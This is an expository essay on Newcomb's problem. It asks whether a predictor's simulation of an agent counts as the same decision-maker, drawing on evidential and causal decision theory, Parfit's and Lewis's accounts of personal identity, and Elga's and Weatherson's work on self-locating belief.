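# Is a simulation of an agent the same decision-maker as the agent?

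## The problem: one choice, two places where it is made

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces a choice that a predictor has already forecast, and the predictor has set the payoffs according to that forecast. Philosophers have mostly used the problem to test theories of rational choice against each other, but it also raises a question about who is choosing. A predictor could make the forecast by running a simulation of the agent. The simulation and the agent who faces the real choice would then go through the same reasoning. Whether they are the same decision-maker, and in what sense, is a different puzzle from the one Nozick published, but it is hard to make much progress on either while ignoring the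 other.

### The boxes and the two theories

One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and she keeps whatever is inside. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and that the predictor is usually right, but she does not know what it predicted.

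| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) states conditions that most tellings leave implicit. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes once the predictor has set them. The agent then has plenty of time to think, plays only once, and cares only about how much money she ends up with. She also knows nothing about herself that would make her think the predictor is better or worse at forecasting her than at forecasting other people. Suppose instead that she is a philosophy graduate student, that the predictor based its forecast only on that fact, and that she knows this and knows that nearly all philosophy graduate students take both boxes. She could then work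 out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, which would remove the puzzle.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the best expected outcome. For each option, she supposes that she takes it, works out how likely the million is on that supposition, and averages the payoffs. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever way she chooses. One-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, because a two-boxer finds the million only when the predictor is wrong. At R = 0.9 that comes to $900,000 against $101,000, so EDT favours one box. One-boxing comes out ahead for any R above 0.5005, so even an unreliable predictor is enough to make the theories disagree. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, reached the same threshold and pointed out how low it is.

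Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. Her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so she uses the same probability of a full box, call it q, for both options. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever q is and however accurate the predictor is. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates, meaning that it does better whether the box is full or empty, which the choice cannot affect.

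The dispute is over how much weight a decision-maker should give to a correlation between her act and something the act does not cause. Nozick tried to settle it with a parallel case, which he retold in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a column Gardner published in 1974. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing baseball would be good evidence that he lacks the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since no career choice can change who someone's father is. A causal decision theorist thinks the same of leaving the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. Nozick was careful about how much the parallel proves, though, and wrote that anyone who offers an easy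 parallel should also explain why the original case seems so much harder.

Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about Newcomb's problem, 89 would have taken one box and 37 both. The usual argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who finds the million would still have done better by taking the thousand as well.

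The ex ante optimal policy is the rule of choice an agent would want to have adopted before entering the problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor who is right 75% of the time. A policy of one-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000 and a policy of two-boxing $251,000, so the optimal policy is to one-box. Many causal theorists can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, because the predictor detects the disposition, even though the act of one-boxing remains irrational when the time comes.

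However, we need to specify when "before" is, because the date can matter. If the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, no policy she adopts later has any causal effect on the forecast, so an agent who ranks policies by their causal effects will still prefer two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues therefore rank policies evidentially, by how well an agent who has the policy can be expected to do, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on.

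This reasoning still differs from EDT's. The difference shows when both boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million before she chooses. Neal notes that defenders of EDT and CDT widely agree that she should then take both, since her choice can no longer give her any evidence about what is in the box. Yet beforehand she would have wanted to be the sort of person who leaves the thousand behind, because the predictor provides a million for that sort of person.

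### A predictor that runs a simulation

The problem doesn't specify how the predictor works. Nozick imagined a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains. Neal describes a predictor who sorts people into categories and checks how each category has chosen in the past. Lewis considered the prime example of a predictive method to be simulation, in which the predictor makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the predicament, and watches what it does. An atom-for-atom duplicate would do. So might a small working model, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, provided that what goes on in the replica corresponds in the right way to what goes on in the agent.

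Suppose an agent called Nora goes through the procedure that Neal lays out. She sits in an examination room while the predictor takes very detailed measurements of her brain and body. A computer then simulates her deliberation faster than real time. It has to simulate the deliberation room as well, because small things can change a decision, such as a memory that happens to surface or a pencil lead that breaks halfway through a calculation. The simulated deliberation ends in a choice, and the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty accordingly. After that, Nora walks into the real deliberation room, thinks the matter through and chooses.

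Nobody can simulate a human being this way. Neal argues that quantum physics rules out a perfect simulation even in principle, because nobody can duplicate a quantum state without disturbing it. He suspects that a close but imperfect simulation of some people would quite often choose differently from them. A program on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to duplicate exactly, but he regards that as a different problem. He still considers simulating people because he sees no other way for a predictor to reach an accuracy like 0.9999.

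The same reasoning happens twice, but the choice it leads to has a different effect each time. If the simulated run ends in one-boxing, $1,000,000 goes into the box. By the time Nora makes her own choice, the million is either there or not, and she only determines which boxes she takes. Switching only the simulated run from two-boxing to one-boxing would add $1,000,000 to what Nora takes home, while switching only her own run would cost her $1,000. Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) gives an early version of the argument that even a causal decision theorist should one-box, since she may be the simulation.

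Nora is the original, the agent whose real choice the predictor is forecasting and who receives the real payoff. Her trajectory (a label used here, not an established term) is the sequence of her states over time, each causing the next and linked by memory: getting out of bed that morning, sitting through the examination, facing the boxes, spending the money. A simulated copy is a process, run by someone else, that reproduces the agent's reasoning but is not a later stage of her trajectory. The run on the predictor's computer is a simulated copy of Nora. When it stops, nothing in her later life continues from it, and when she sits down at the boxes she has no memory of having chosen already. Neal uses "real" and "simulated" Participant instead, but "original" is slightly better because it leaves open whether the simulation is a real thinker too.

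The line between the two is less clear than the labels make it look. The copy's first state also comes from Nora, through the examination, and if the copy has experiences, it will seem to remember getting out of bed. One could say that the copy falls outside her trajectory because it was produced through a measurement and somebody else's computer, but whether that is a good enough reason is already a question about identity.

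### What "the same decision-maker" could mean

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson describes the flesh-and-blood agent and the predictor's simulation as two entities, "tethered together" and with common interests, and then asks who is to say that you are not the simulation. The passage contains three separate issues. That there are two entities is a claim about identity, which one you are is a question of knowledge, and the tether concerns choice. People who call the simulation "the same decision-maker" as the original may have any of these issues in mind.

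Whether the copy is the same person as Nora bears on whether the end of the simulated run is in any sense her death, and on whether she should expect, as Aaronson puts it, to "wake up" as the simulation. But deciding whether they are the same person does not settle how she should choose. Their choices may be linked closely enough to matter even if they are two people, as twins are. They may also choose differently while counting as one person in two places, for example if each run decides by tossing a coin and one lands heads and the other tails. Neal uses cases of random choice to argue against treating the two as one person who necessarily makes the same choice twice.

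Nora may also be unable to tell which run she is in. A belief about this is a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells the standard illustration, which is John Perry's. Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering around the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, and he could go on reading for years without working out that he is the man in the biography and that this is the building. Similarly, an agent in Nora's position might know that a simulated run happens first and a real choice follows, that both end in one-boxing, and that Nora goes home with $1,000,000, and still not know whether she is now the one in the computer or the one in the room.

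Whether a run knows it is the simulation is a separate question from whether the copy is the same person as Nora. Suppose the predictor gives the simulated room green walls, leaves the real room white, and tells Nora so beforehand. Each run can now tell which it is by looking at the walls. The paint presumably doesn't affect whether the copy is the same person as Nora, but it may well affect how useful the forecast is, because the run with green walls has a reason to one-box that the run with white walls lacks.

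The remaining question is whether Nora should choose as though her choice settled both runs. Lewis thought not. He held that a person should take the thousand however certain he is that his replica will decide as he does, because taking it doesn't affect whether he gets his million. Cooper and colleagues distinguish two lines of thought among those who disagree with his conclusion. On the first, the agent is in one of the two runs but doesn't know which, so she influences either the forecast or the physical taking of boxes, but not both. On the second, which includes functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as if fixing the output of her decision algorithm wherever it runs, so a single choice affects both. An agent could one-box for either reason, but only the second line treats the choice in the two runs as a single decision.

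Reasoning is called "acausal" when it takes into account a dependence between choices even though neither choice causes the other. The standard example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, in which two isolated people who think alike must each decide whether to cooperate. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other does too, although no signal passes between them. Leslie (1991) used the term "quasi-causing" for ensuring what a double does without causing it. Nora's situation contains both causal and acausal links. The copy's choice causes the predictor to fill the box. Her own choice at the table does not cause the copy's choice, which is over before she sits down. When the two choices agree, they do so because both came from her state in the examination room. An evidential theorist lets that agreement count in Nora's decision, and a causal theorist does not. Neither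 has to suppose that anything travels backwards in time. Lewis observed that the predictive process could just as well run during or after the choice, as long as the choice does not affect its result.

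## What makes something a continuation of an agent, and what makes it a copy

It seems natural to call the woman at the boxes Nora and the run on the predictor's computer a copy, even though the run starts from Nora's own state. Philosophers of personal identity have tried to explain differences like this. Few of them had predictors in mind, but their accounts apply fairly directly to Nora's case.

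### What joins the stages of a life

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguishes two kinds of sameness. Two white billiard balls may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, without being numerically identical, meaning one and the same ball. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer exactly as it was, but it is still the same ball. So a simulation could be exactly like Nora and still not be her.

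On what Parfit calls the standard view, a red ball is the same ball as an earlier white one if a continuous path through space and time joins them. There must be a ball at every point on the path, and its existence at each point must be part of the cause of its existence at the next. The Physical Criterion of personal identity applies the same idea to brains. Someone today is the same person as someone in the past if enough of the earlier person's brain still exists and is now hers, and this continuity has not branched.

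The rival account, the Psychological Criterion, descends from Locke, who suggested that a person is whoever had the experiences she now remembers. Taken strictly, this can't be right, because Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt that morning and yet was the person who had put it on. He repairs the idea with chains of memory. Nora may remember nothing of a particular day twenty years ago, but she remembers yesterday, yesterday she remembered the day before, and so on back. Parfit also counts other direct connections, such as the one between an intention and the act that carries it out, or the persistence of a belief or a desire. Two stages are strongly connected if the number of direct connections over a day is at least half the number that is normal in nearly every actual life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of these strong connections. Parfit needs the chain because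 identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), while strong connectedness is not, since it fades over the years.

Bishop Butler objected that memory presupposes identity, and so cannot explain it, because people can remember only their own experiences. Parfit answers with a wider notion, quasi-memory. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody had it, and her apparent memory causally depends on it in the right way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, and Jane then seems to recall lightning over a Venetian church, although she has never been to Italy. With this term, we can say that the predictor's run quasi-remembers Nora getting out of bed without first deciding whether the run is Nora.

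Versions of the Psychological Criterion differ on what may cause psychological continuity. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain. The wide version allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause.

### The teletransporter and the branch line

Parfit applies these criteria to an imagined teleporter. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's brain and body while destroying them. It sends the recording by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an exact Replica out of new matter. The traveller has died according to the Physical Criterion and the narrow Psychological Criterion, but he has survived according to the two wider versions of the Psychological Criterion.

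Later the operators install a new scanner that leaves the traveller's body intact. He steps out, thinks the machine has failed, and learns that the scan has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. His Replica, already on Mars, tries to console him over the intercom. The Replica will look after the children and finish the traveller's book, since he has all the drafts and intentions. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. He writes, "When I pinch myself, he feels nothing," and here it seems clear that the traveller and his Replica are two people.

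The predictor's examination works like the new scanner, except that it doesn't damage the heart. None of Nora's brain goes into the computer, so the run does not continue her on either the Physical Criterion or the narrow Psychological Criterion. To apply the wider versions of the Psychological Criterion, we have to assume that a program can have a psychology, because Parfit's Replica is organic. Given that assumption, a good scan and a good simulation look like a reliable cause of continuity, and only the condition that continuity must not branch can exclude the run.

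But under that condition, branching ends identity along both branches, so Nora would cease to exist because somebody started a program in another building. She would have survived if the predictor had used a questionnaire instead. This is hard to believe, since all she did was walk down a corridor. Requiring continuity to have its normal cause avoids the problem, because only the woman at the boxes is continuous with the earlier Nora in that way. The run is then a mere copy because of how it came about, even if it thinks exactly as she does.

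It could not tell the difference from its own thinking. Suppose that just before pressing the button, the traveller thinks that snow is falling. The Replica becomes conscious on Mars, seems to have just had that thought, and concludes that it must be cold. He believes he had both thoughts, but he had only the second. Likewise, if a predictor started its simulation halfway through Nora's deliberation, the simulation would believe it had worked out premises that Nora had worked out.

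On the Physical Criterion and the narrow Psychological Criterion, the run was never Nora, and that doesn't change when the predictor switches it off after it has chosen. On the wider versions, the branching has already happened by then. If so short a branch didn't count, whether Nora survived her scan would depend on how soon the predictor switched the run off.

Parfit thinks identity matters less than people suppose. In his view, psychological continuity and connectedness, which he calls Relation R, are what matter in survival, whatever their cause. He concludes that the dying traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, because Relation R links the traveller to a Replica who will live another forty years. In Nora's case the roles are reversed, with the copy on the short branch and the original on the long one.

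On this view, the copy stands to lose whatever happened to it after the scan, perhaps an hour of thinking. Nora will spend a matching hour and may go through the same steps, but her memory of that hour won't come from the copy's. In an example of Parfit's, a climber is knocked unconscious, and his companion later tells him what he had shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. The apparent memory is accurate, but he isn't remembering, because it comes from what he was told. Nora's tie to the copy's hour is weaker still, since she receives nothing from it except the contents of a box. So Relation R holds between the scanned Nora and each branch, but nothing continues the copy's deliberation.

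### Two people with one past

David Lewis proposed a different treatment of division in his 1976 paper "Survival and Identity". He thinks of a person as made up of stages, each a physical object that walks, talks and thinks as a person does but lasts only a short time. When one person seems to divide into two, Lewis holds that there were two people all along, who shared every stage before the division. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares them to two roads that run together for a stretch and then fork.

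If the predictor's run counts as stages of a person, then two people shared Nora's life before the scan. One goes on to the boxes, and the other continues in the computer and ends there. The run is therefore a continuation of someone who entered the scanner, but not of the person who will take the money home.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, discusses a similar case, adapted from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records a client's mind from time to time, and if she has a fatal accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis treats the recording as the moment of division. One person dies in the accident soon afterwards, and the other wakes up in the new body. Dying early does not make the first any less a person. By the same reasoning, switching off the predictor's run shortens its future but does not change its past.

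A drawback of the account is that the number of people at breakfast depends on what the predictor does in the afternoon. If it runs the simulation a thousand times, there were a thousand and one people at breakfast. Lewis softens this by letting us count people as one before a division if they have been the same up to then. Parfit was not much reassured. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, he compared the proposal to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

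Parfit's main objection was that Lewis could not, as he hoped, keep both the philosophical thesis that psychological continuity is what matters in survival and the common-sense view that identity is what matters. Suppose two people share their early stages, but one dies soon after the division while the other lives for years. The shared stage is continuous with the survivor's later stages, so on the philosophical thesis the short-lived person has what matters. But those later stages belong to the other person, so Parfit suggests that the wrong person survives.

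Lewis replied that the shared stage does the thinking for both people. It cannot want one thing on behalf of one person and something else on behalf of the other, so neither can have the plain desire that he himself survive. The nearest they can have is a plural desire, either the weak desire that at least one of them survives, which is fulfilled, or the strong desire that both do, which is not. Lewis thinks people's ordinary wish to survive amounts to the weak desire in such a case. But he also concedes that the short-lived person does not himself survive. That is most of what Parfit was arguing for, and it is difficult to see how identity and what matters can still coincide once Lewis has conceded it.

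The point about shared thoughts also applies to choices. Suppose Nora resolves before the scan to take one box. On Lewis's account, that is a single resolution belonging to two people. She can't make it for only one of them unless she attaches a condition they could check later, such as the colour of the walls. After the scan there are two deliberations, and nothing in the account makes them one, so the two people no longer share a single decision-maker. Lewis could accept all of this and still recommend taking both boxes, as he did.

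### What a predictor might run

So far the predictor has been running something very like Nora, but it may not need to. The table lists some alternatives by what each has in common with her.

| What the predictor uses | Memories and reasoning | Surroundings | Goals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Same | Same | Same | Same, apart from chance |
| Copy in altered surroundings | Same at the start | Different | Same | Same if the differences don't influence it |
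| Copy with altered goals | Largely the same | Same | Different | Same if the change doesn't bear on it |
| Program that matches only the choice | May be quite different | May be absent | May be absent or opposite | Same |
| Proof or statistical rule | None | None | None | Forecast without anyone making it |

An exact copy has the same observations and internal states as the original up to the moment of choice, but the two can still act differently if chance plays a role. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent by her policy, the probability with which she takes each action, and count as a copy anything that always has the same policy. The agent and her copy draw their actions separately. If Nora takes one box with probability 0.7, so does her copy, and the two agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3).

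Their framework leaves out what each copy observes, so it doesn't distinguish an exact copy from a decision-theoretic copy, which acts as the agent does in the relevant situations but may differ in other ways. The omission doesn't affect expected payoff calculations, because payoffs depend only on who does what. It does matter to an agent who wonders which copy she might be, because she would use those observations as evidence.

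A predictor short of computing power might simplify the simulated surroundings. Cooper and colleagues also allow the copy's options to have different labels, so the simulated agent might choose between a red and a blue button, as long as the predictor knows which button stands for which choice at the boxes. Neither change weakens the copy's psychological connection to the scanned Nora, just as a person who wakes up in a strange room is still connected to her earlier self in the usual ways. But either change could make the prediction less accurate, because a strange room can change what somebody decides.

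Changing the copy's goals is more disruptive, and it can make the copy useless for predicting Nora while barely reducing how far it continues her. Parfit, adapting an example from Bernard Williams, imagines a surgeon with a row of switches, each of which replaces a few of the patient's memories and traits with Napoleon's. By psychological standards, the patient is clearly still himself after two or three switches, and after all of them no psychological connection is left. A defender of the Psychological Criterion can say that somewhere in the middle the question of whether he has survived has no answer, and that someone who knew exactly which connections still held would know all there was to know. Now suppose the predictor edits its copy of Nora so that the copy dislikes coffee. The forecast will be almost as accurate as before. Suppose instead that it edits the copy to no longer care about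 money. That is still one change among thousands of memories, beliefs and habits, so by Parfit's way of counting the copy remains almost entirely Nora, but it is worthless as a guide to what Nora will do at the boxes.

A program that matches only an agent's choice could be one line long. If Nora is going to take one box, a program that prints "one box" predicts her choice correctly. It is not a copy in Cooper and colleagues' sense, though, because a copy has to match the agent for every policy she might adopt, and this program would still print "one box" if Nora had settled on two. If the predictor would have written a different program in that case, then the process that determined which program to write was tracking her, and we should ask how that process worked.

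The process behind the prediction might not have resembled an agent. With the source code of an artificial agent, a predictor could perhaps prove that the program will take one box without running it. Or it could rely on statistics about people of a certain type. Nora can't tell from the success rate which method it used. Cooper and colleagues show that a predictor can be right 75% of the time by tossing a coin, running a faithful simulation on tails, and guessing at random on heads. A statistical rule could be right just as often without any simulation.

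Cooper and colleagues also mention a predictor that reads the agent's code and directly computes the probability of each action. This is not quite a run of the agent or a rule about her. No single run of Nora outputs 0.7, since each run ends in one choice or the other. They raise the case as a question about their own simulation models and discuss only one way of handling it, which gives recommendations they find unintuitive and at odds with the ex ante optimal policy.

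They suggest that perhaps the agent should identify with the prediction even when the predictor runs no simulation. One possible justification is that whom an agent identifies with should depend only on behavioural or functional properties. But something can match an agent's behaviour without sharing her functional properties. A proof that Nora will take one box matches her behaviour, but no step in it involves anyone being tempted by the extra thousand. It has no memories of her morning and carries out no intention of hers, so it would not be a continuation of Nora by either Parfit's criteria or Lewis's. If she identified with it, her only reason would be that its result matches her choice. That may be a good enough reason in decision theory, but it is very different from the reason a traveller might have for identifying with his Replica.

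### A simulation with the opposite goals

Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory, went further in an online discussion of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He argued that an accurate simulation only has to make the same decisions as the agent in decision problems. It could even be an anti-rational agent with the opposite utility function, meaning that it ranks outcomes in reverse order.

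Suppose Nora is an evidential theorist, who values one-boxing above two-boxing. A second agent hates money, ranks the two options the other way round, and always picks the one she values least, so she also takes one box. Reversing both the ranking and the rule of choice leaves behaviour unchanged, in this problem and in every other.

Leong concluded that we must distinguish "you in a situation" from "a simulation of you in that situation", at least when we begin to analyse a problem. He was taking the standpoint of an observer outside the universe who can see everything that happens in it, and did not claim that the agent could tell which of the two she is. The distinction mattered to him because of problems like the transparent boxes. If the predictor is perfect and Nora herself sees the million, she is going to take one box and has nothing left to decide. The problem is worth posing only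 if "Nora sees a full box" also covers the case where only a simulation of Nora sees it. Leong was willing to read it that way, but he wanted the step justified.

One participant replied that a perfect simulation makes every relevant decision identically and so is "pretty much just you". Another thought the anti-rational agent was a contrived description, like calling a ball an inside-out ball whose surface has moved inwards by twice the radius. That seems a fair complaint about the description's usefulness, but it doesn't answer the logical point that if matching choices were enough to make something Nora, the money-hater would be Nora too.

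The more serious reply was a thought experiment about the boundary between a person and a simulation. It replaces someone's neurons with tiny machines one at a time, then moves the whole system into software, then simplifies the software, until finally nobody runs it and mathematicians just prove theorems about what it would do. At no point does the person obviously give way to a simulation. The commenter argued that decision theory therefore cannot have separate rules for a person and her simulations, just as it cannot have one rule for dogs and another for everything else, because some animals would be borderline dogs. The commenter invited anyone who disagreed to propose a sharp cut-off, or a sliding scale of "simulatedness", and to explain where it enters the theory.

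Parfit had considered a related series, in which scientists replace 1%, 50% or 99% of a person's cells with exact duplicates. No experiment could find the dividing line, since each resulting person would believe himself to be the original. Parfit compared this to heaps of sand. There is no precise number of grains at which a heap begins, but one grain is still not a heap, so he did not conclude that the two ends of the series are the same. Leong answered similarly. He was open to some simulations being the agent in some sense, which is compatible with a fuzzy boundary, but he objected to assuming from the start that all of them are.

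The reply also leaves out a difference between the replacement series and Newcomb's problem. Someone whose neurons are replaced by machines one by one is a single agent throughout, and she would still be the one who walks up to the boxes at the end. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's simulation are two processes, and their choices have different effects whatever hardware they run on. A causal theorist can therefore treat the two differently without saying anything about neurons or silicon.

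The reply does damage any theory that makes the right choice depend on whether a process is "really" the agent. Some decision theorists avoid the issue by using "you" more broadly. Nate Soares, for example, uses it to refer to every instance of the algorithm at once.

### Later selves

Even without copies, an agent is not clearly a single decision-maker over time, because people often deal with their later selves as if with somebody else. Nora sets her alarm clock based on a guess about how sleepy she will be in the morning, and she puts it across the room because she expects her later self to want it off. She has only an imperfect model of that later self, whose aims at seven o'clock are not quite hers. When she wakes, she may feel guilty about letting down the self who set the alarm.

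Parfit stressed that psychological connectedness comes in degrees within ordinary lives. A person is less connected to herself in old age than to herself next year. Some people care less about their distant future because less of what they now hope for and love will last that long, and they may knowingly act against their own long-term interest. Parfit argues that if Relation R is what matters, it cannot be irrational to care less where the relation is weaker, although most people would call such behavior irrational.

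The division also appears in formal work. Cooper and colleagues describe a prisoner called Theodora, who takes a drug that stops her forming new memories and wakes twice to face the same decision about whether to testify against her twin. She is one person on any ordinary view, but their model treats her two choices as separate draws from a single policy. Their version of causal decision theory goes further, because an agent evaluating a present act takes her own behaviour at other times as given, just as she does other people's behaviour.

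So Nora may sincerely intend at breakfast to take one box and be wrong about what she will do. After an hour in front of the boxes, with a visible $1,000 within reach, she may decide to take both. An exact copy that goes through the same hour will probably make the same choice, although it is not part of her later life. The predictor would therefore predict her choice better by consulting the copy than by asking Nora at breakfast.

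## Whether an agent can know that it is not the simulation

An exact copy of Nora would have the same apparent memories as Nora, so she can't rule out being the copy just by consulting her memory. Philosophers disagree about what she should believe, and some think reason doesn't require her to believe anything in particular.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Adam Elga imagines Dr. Evil, a villain on a moon base who is about to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are now reading the message. If Dup does not surrender, the Force will torture him. Whether Dr. Evil should surrender depends partly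 on what he wants and partly on whether he can still be sure that he is Dr. Evil.

Dr. Evil might think he can know that he is not Dup, since he remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind. Elga compares him to O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00 he remembers no earlier waking, but he would remember none at 2:00 either, so he has no reason to be confident that it is 1:00. Similarly, Dup seems to remember an evil childhood. Elga advises trusting the memories as an accurate record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but not trusting that it happened to oneself. This is close to treating them as what Parfit called quasi-memories.

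Elga then asks how uncertain Dr. Evil should be. In his terms, a centered world is a possible world with one person and one time picked out in it, so it fully describes a situation someone could be in. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people picked out could not tell their states apart from the inside. Elga's indifference principle is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence, or degree of belief. So Dr. Evil should think he is just as likely to be Dup as to be Dr. Evil.

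Without the restriction to one possible world, Nora would have to consider herself as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary woman in an ordinary room, which Elga calls absurd. His principle applies only once she believes that her own world contains someone else in the same subjective state.

### The argument from the coin

Elga tries to derive the principle from simpler claims. In his example, researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. Elga then has the researchers also toss a coin overnight, with a 10% chance of heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication, so it shouldn't affect who Al thinks he is, but Elga uses its probabilities in the derivation.

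When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%. If he then learned that he was Al, it should stay at 10%, because the toss had nothing to do with who he is. Elga's controversial premise is that it should also stay at 10% if he instead learned that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

Learning that he is Al would leave his credence in heads at 10%, so "Al and tails" must be nine times as likely as "Al and heads". By the controversial premise, "duplicate and tails" is also nine times as likely as "Al and heads". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. "Al and heads" gets a ninth of that, which is 5%, and the remaining 5% goes to "duplicate and heads". Al should therefore have a credence of 50% (45% plus 5%) that he is Al.

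To defend the controversial premise, Elga changes the case so that only one person wakes. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let Al wake and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails they do the reverse. Whoever wakes has exactly the strange piece of information. Elga argues that it gives him no evidence about the coin, because he knew all along that somebody would wake up feeling this way. If he trusted his memories instead, he would conclude that he was Al and that the coin had landed heads. But whoever woke would draw the same conclusion regardless of how the coin had landed, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten.

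Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this reasoning is circular. Al does learn something relevant when he wakes, which is that he is Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. What he should infer about the coin depends on how likely he already thought it was that he was Al. Suppose he would be 90% confident of being Al in the version where both people wake. "Al and heads" then has a probability of 9% (0.9 × 0.1), and so does "duplicate and tails" (0.1 × 0.9). Learning that one of these is true should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he started with equal credences in being Al and being the duplicate, which is what Elga set out to prove.

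When Azhar and colleagues put this to Elga, he replied that one can accept the controversial premise because it is appealing in itself, without deriving it from indifference. They don't find it appealing. The premise does get some support from the fact that most people who trusted their memories in the coma case would be wrong. However, this will persuade only someone who already thinks that Al should judge a rule for forming beliefs by how well it serves whoever wakes up, including duplicates. So the derivation probably fails, although Azhar and colleagues still regard equal credence as a reasonable default for someone with no reason to favour either hypothesis.

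### Weatherson's objections

Brian Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, criticizes both the argument and the principle. One of his objections comes from externalism, the view that a person's evidence depends on how she is related to the world and not only on how things seem to her. On Timothy Williamson's version, if Nora knows that she has hands, then her having hands is part of her evidence, and it is inconsistent with her being a program. A program to which everything seemed the same would have less evidence. Weatherson admits that this won't persuade Elga, who presumably rejects externalism. But he points out that Elga must also reject a more modest position, on which Al doesn't know whether externalism is true and so doesn't know whether his credences should change. Even if externalism is true and Nora has evidence that she is the original, any method she could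 use to check that she has this evidence would also seem to the copy to succeed.

Another objection concerns which predicaments count as similar. Dakota, a student, is one of a thousand duplicates, each in a cell of a different colour. The colours change so gradually around the colour wheel that nobody can tell any cell from the next. Indifference then seems to require equal credence in being in neighbouring cells all the way round, so Dakota, looking at green walls, should think it just as likely that she is in the red cell as in a green one. Weatherson, who raises the objection, also offers a repair, which is to count two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same predicaments. Neighbouring cells do not meet this condition.

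His cases with infinitely many duplicates are harder to repair. Suppose Dr. Evil makes infinitely many copies of Morgan and gives each a serial number. By indifference, Morgan must assign each number a probability of zero, although she is certain that she has one of them. This violates countable additivity, the principle that the probability of a list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities, even when the list is infinite.

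Weatherson argues that the mere possibility of infinity causes trouble for indifference. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him on a six. On any other number he will release Odysseus for the time being, make two duplicates of him, tell them the same story and roll again for both. If they escape, he will make four more, and he will keep doubling the number of new duplicates until a six comes up. Whichever Odysseus is listening, the chance of a six on his roll is one in six. But Dr. Evil tortures one Odysseus if there is only ever one, two if there are three, and four if there are seven. The proportion is above a half for every possible total, so Odysseus also seems to have reason to think that torture is more likely than not. This conflict couldn't arise with a fixed limit on the number of rounds, because the overall probability has to be an average of the probabilities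 in the separate cases, however one divides them up. Weatherson says that the argument is persuasive rather than conclusive. It gives us some reason to doubt that indifference is fully general, but not much reason to doubt it for Nora, whose predictor runs one simulation.

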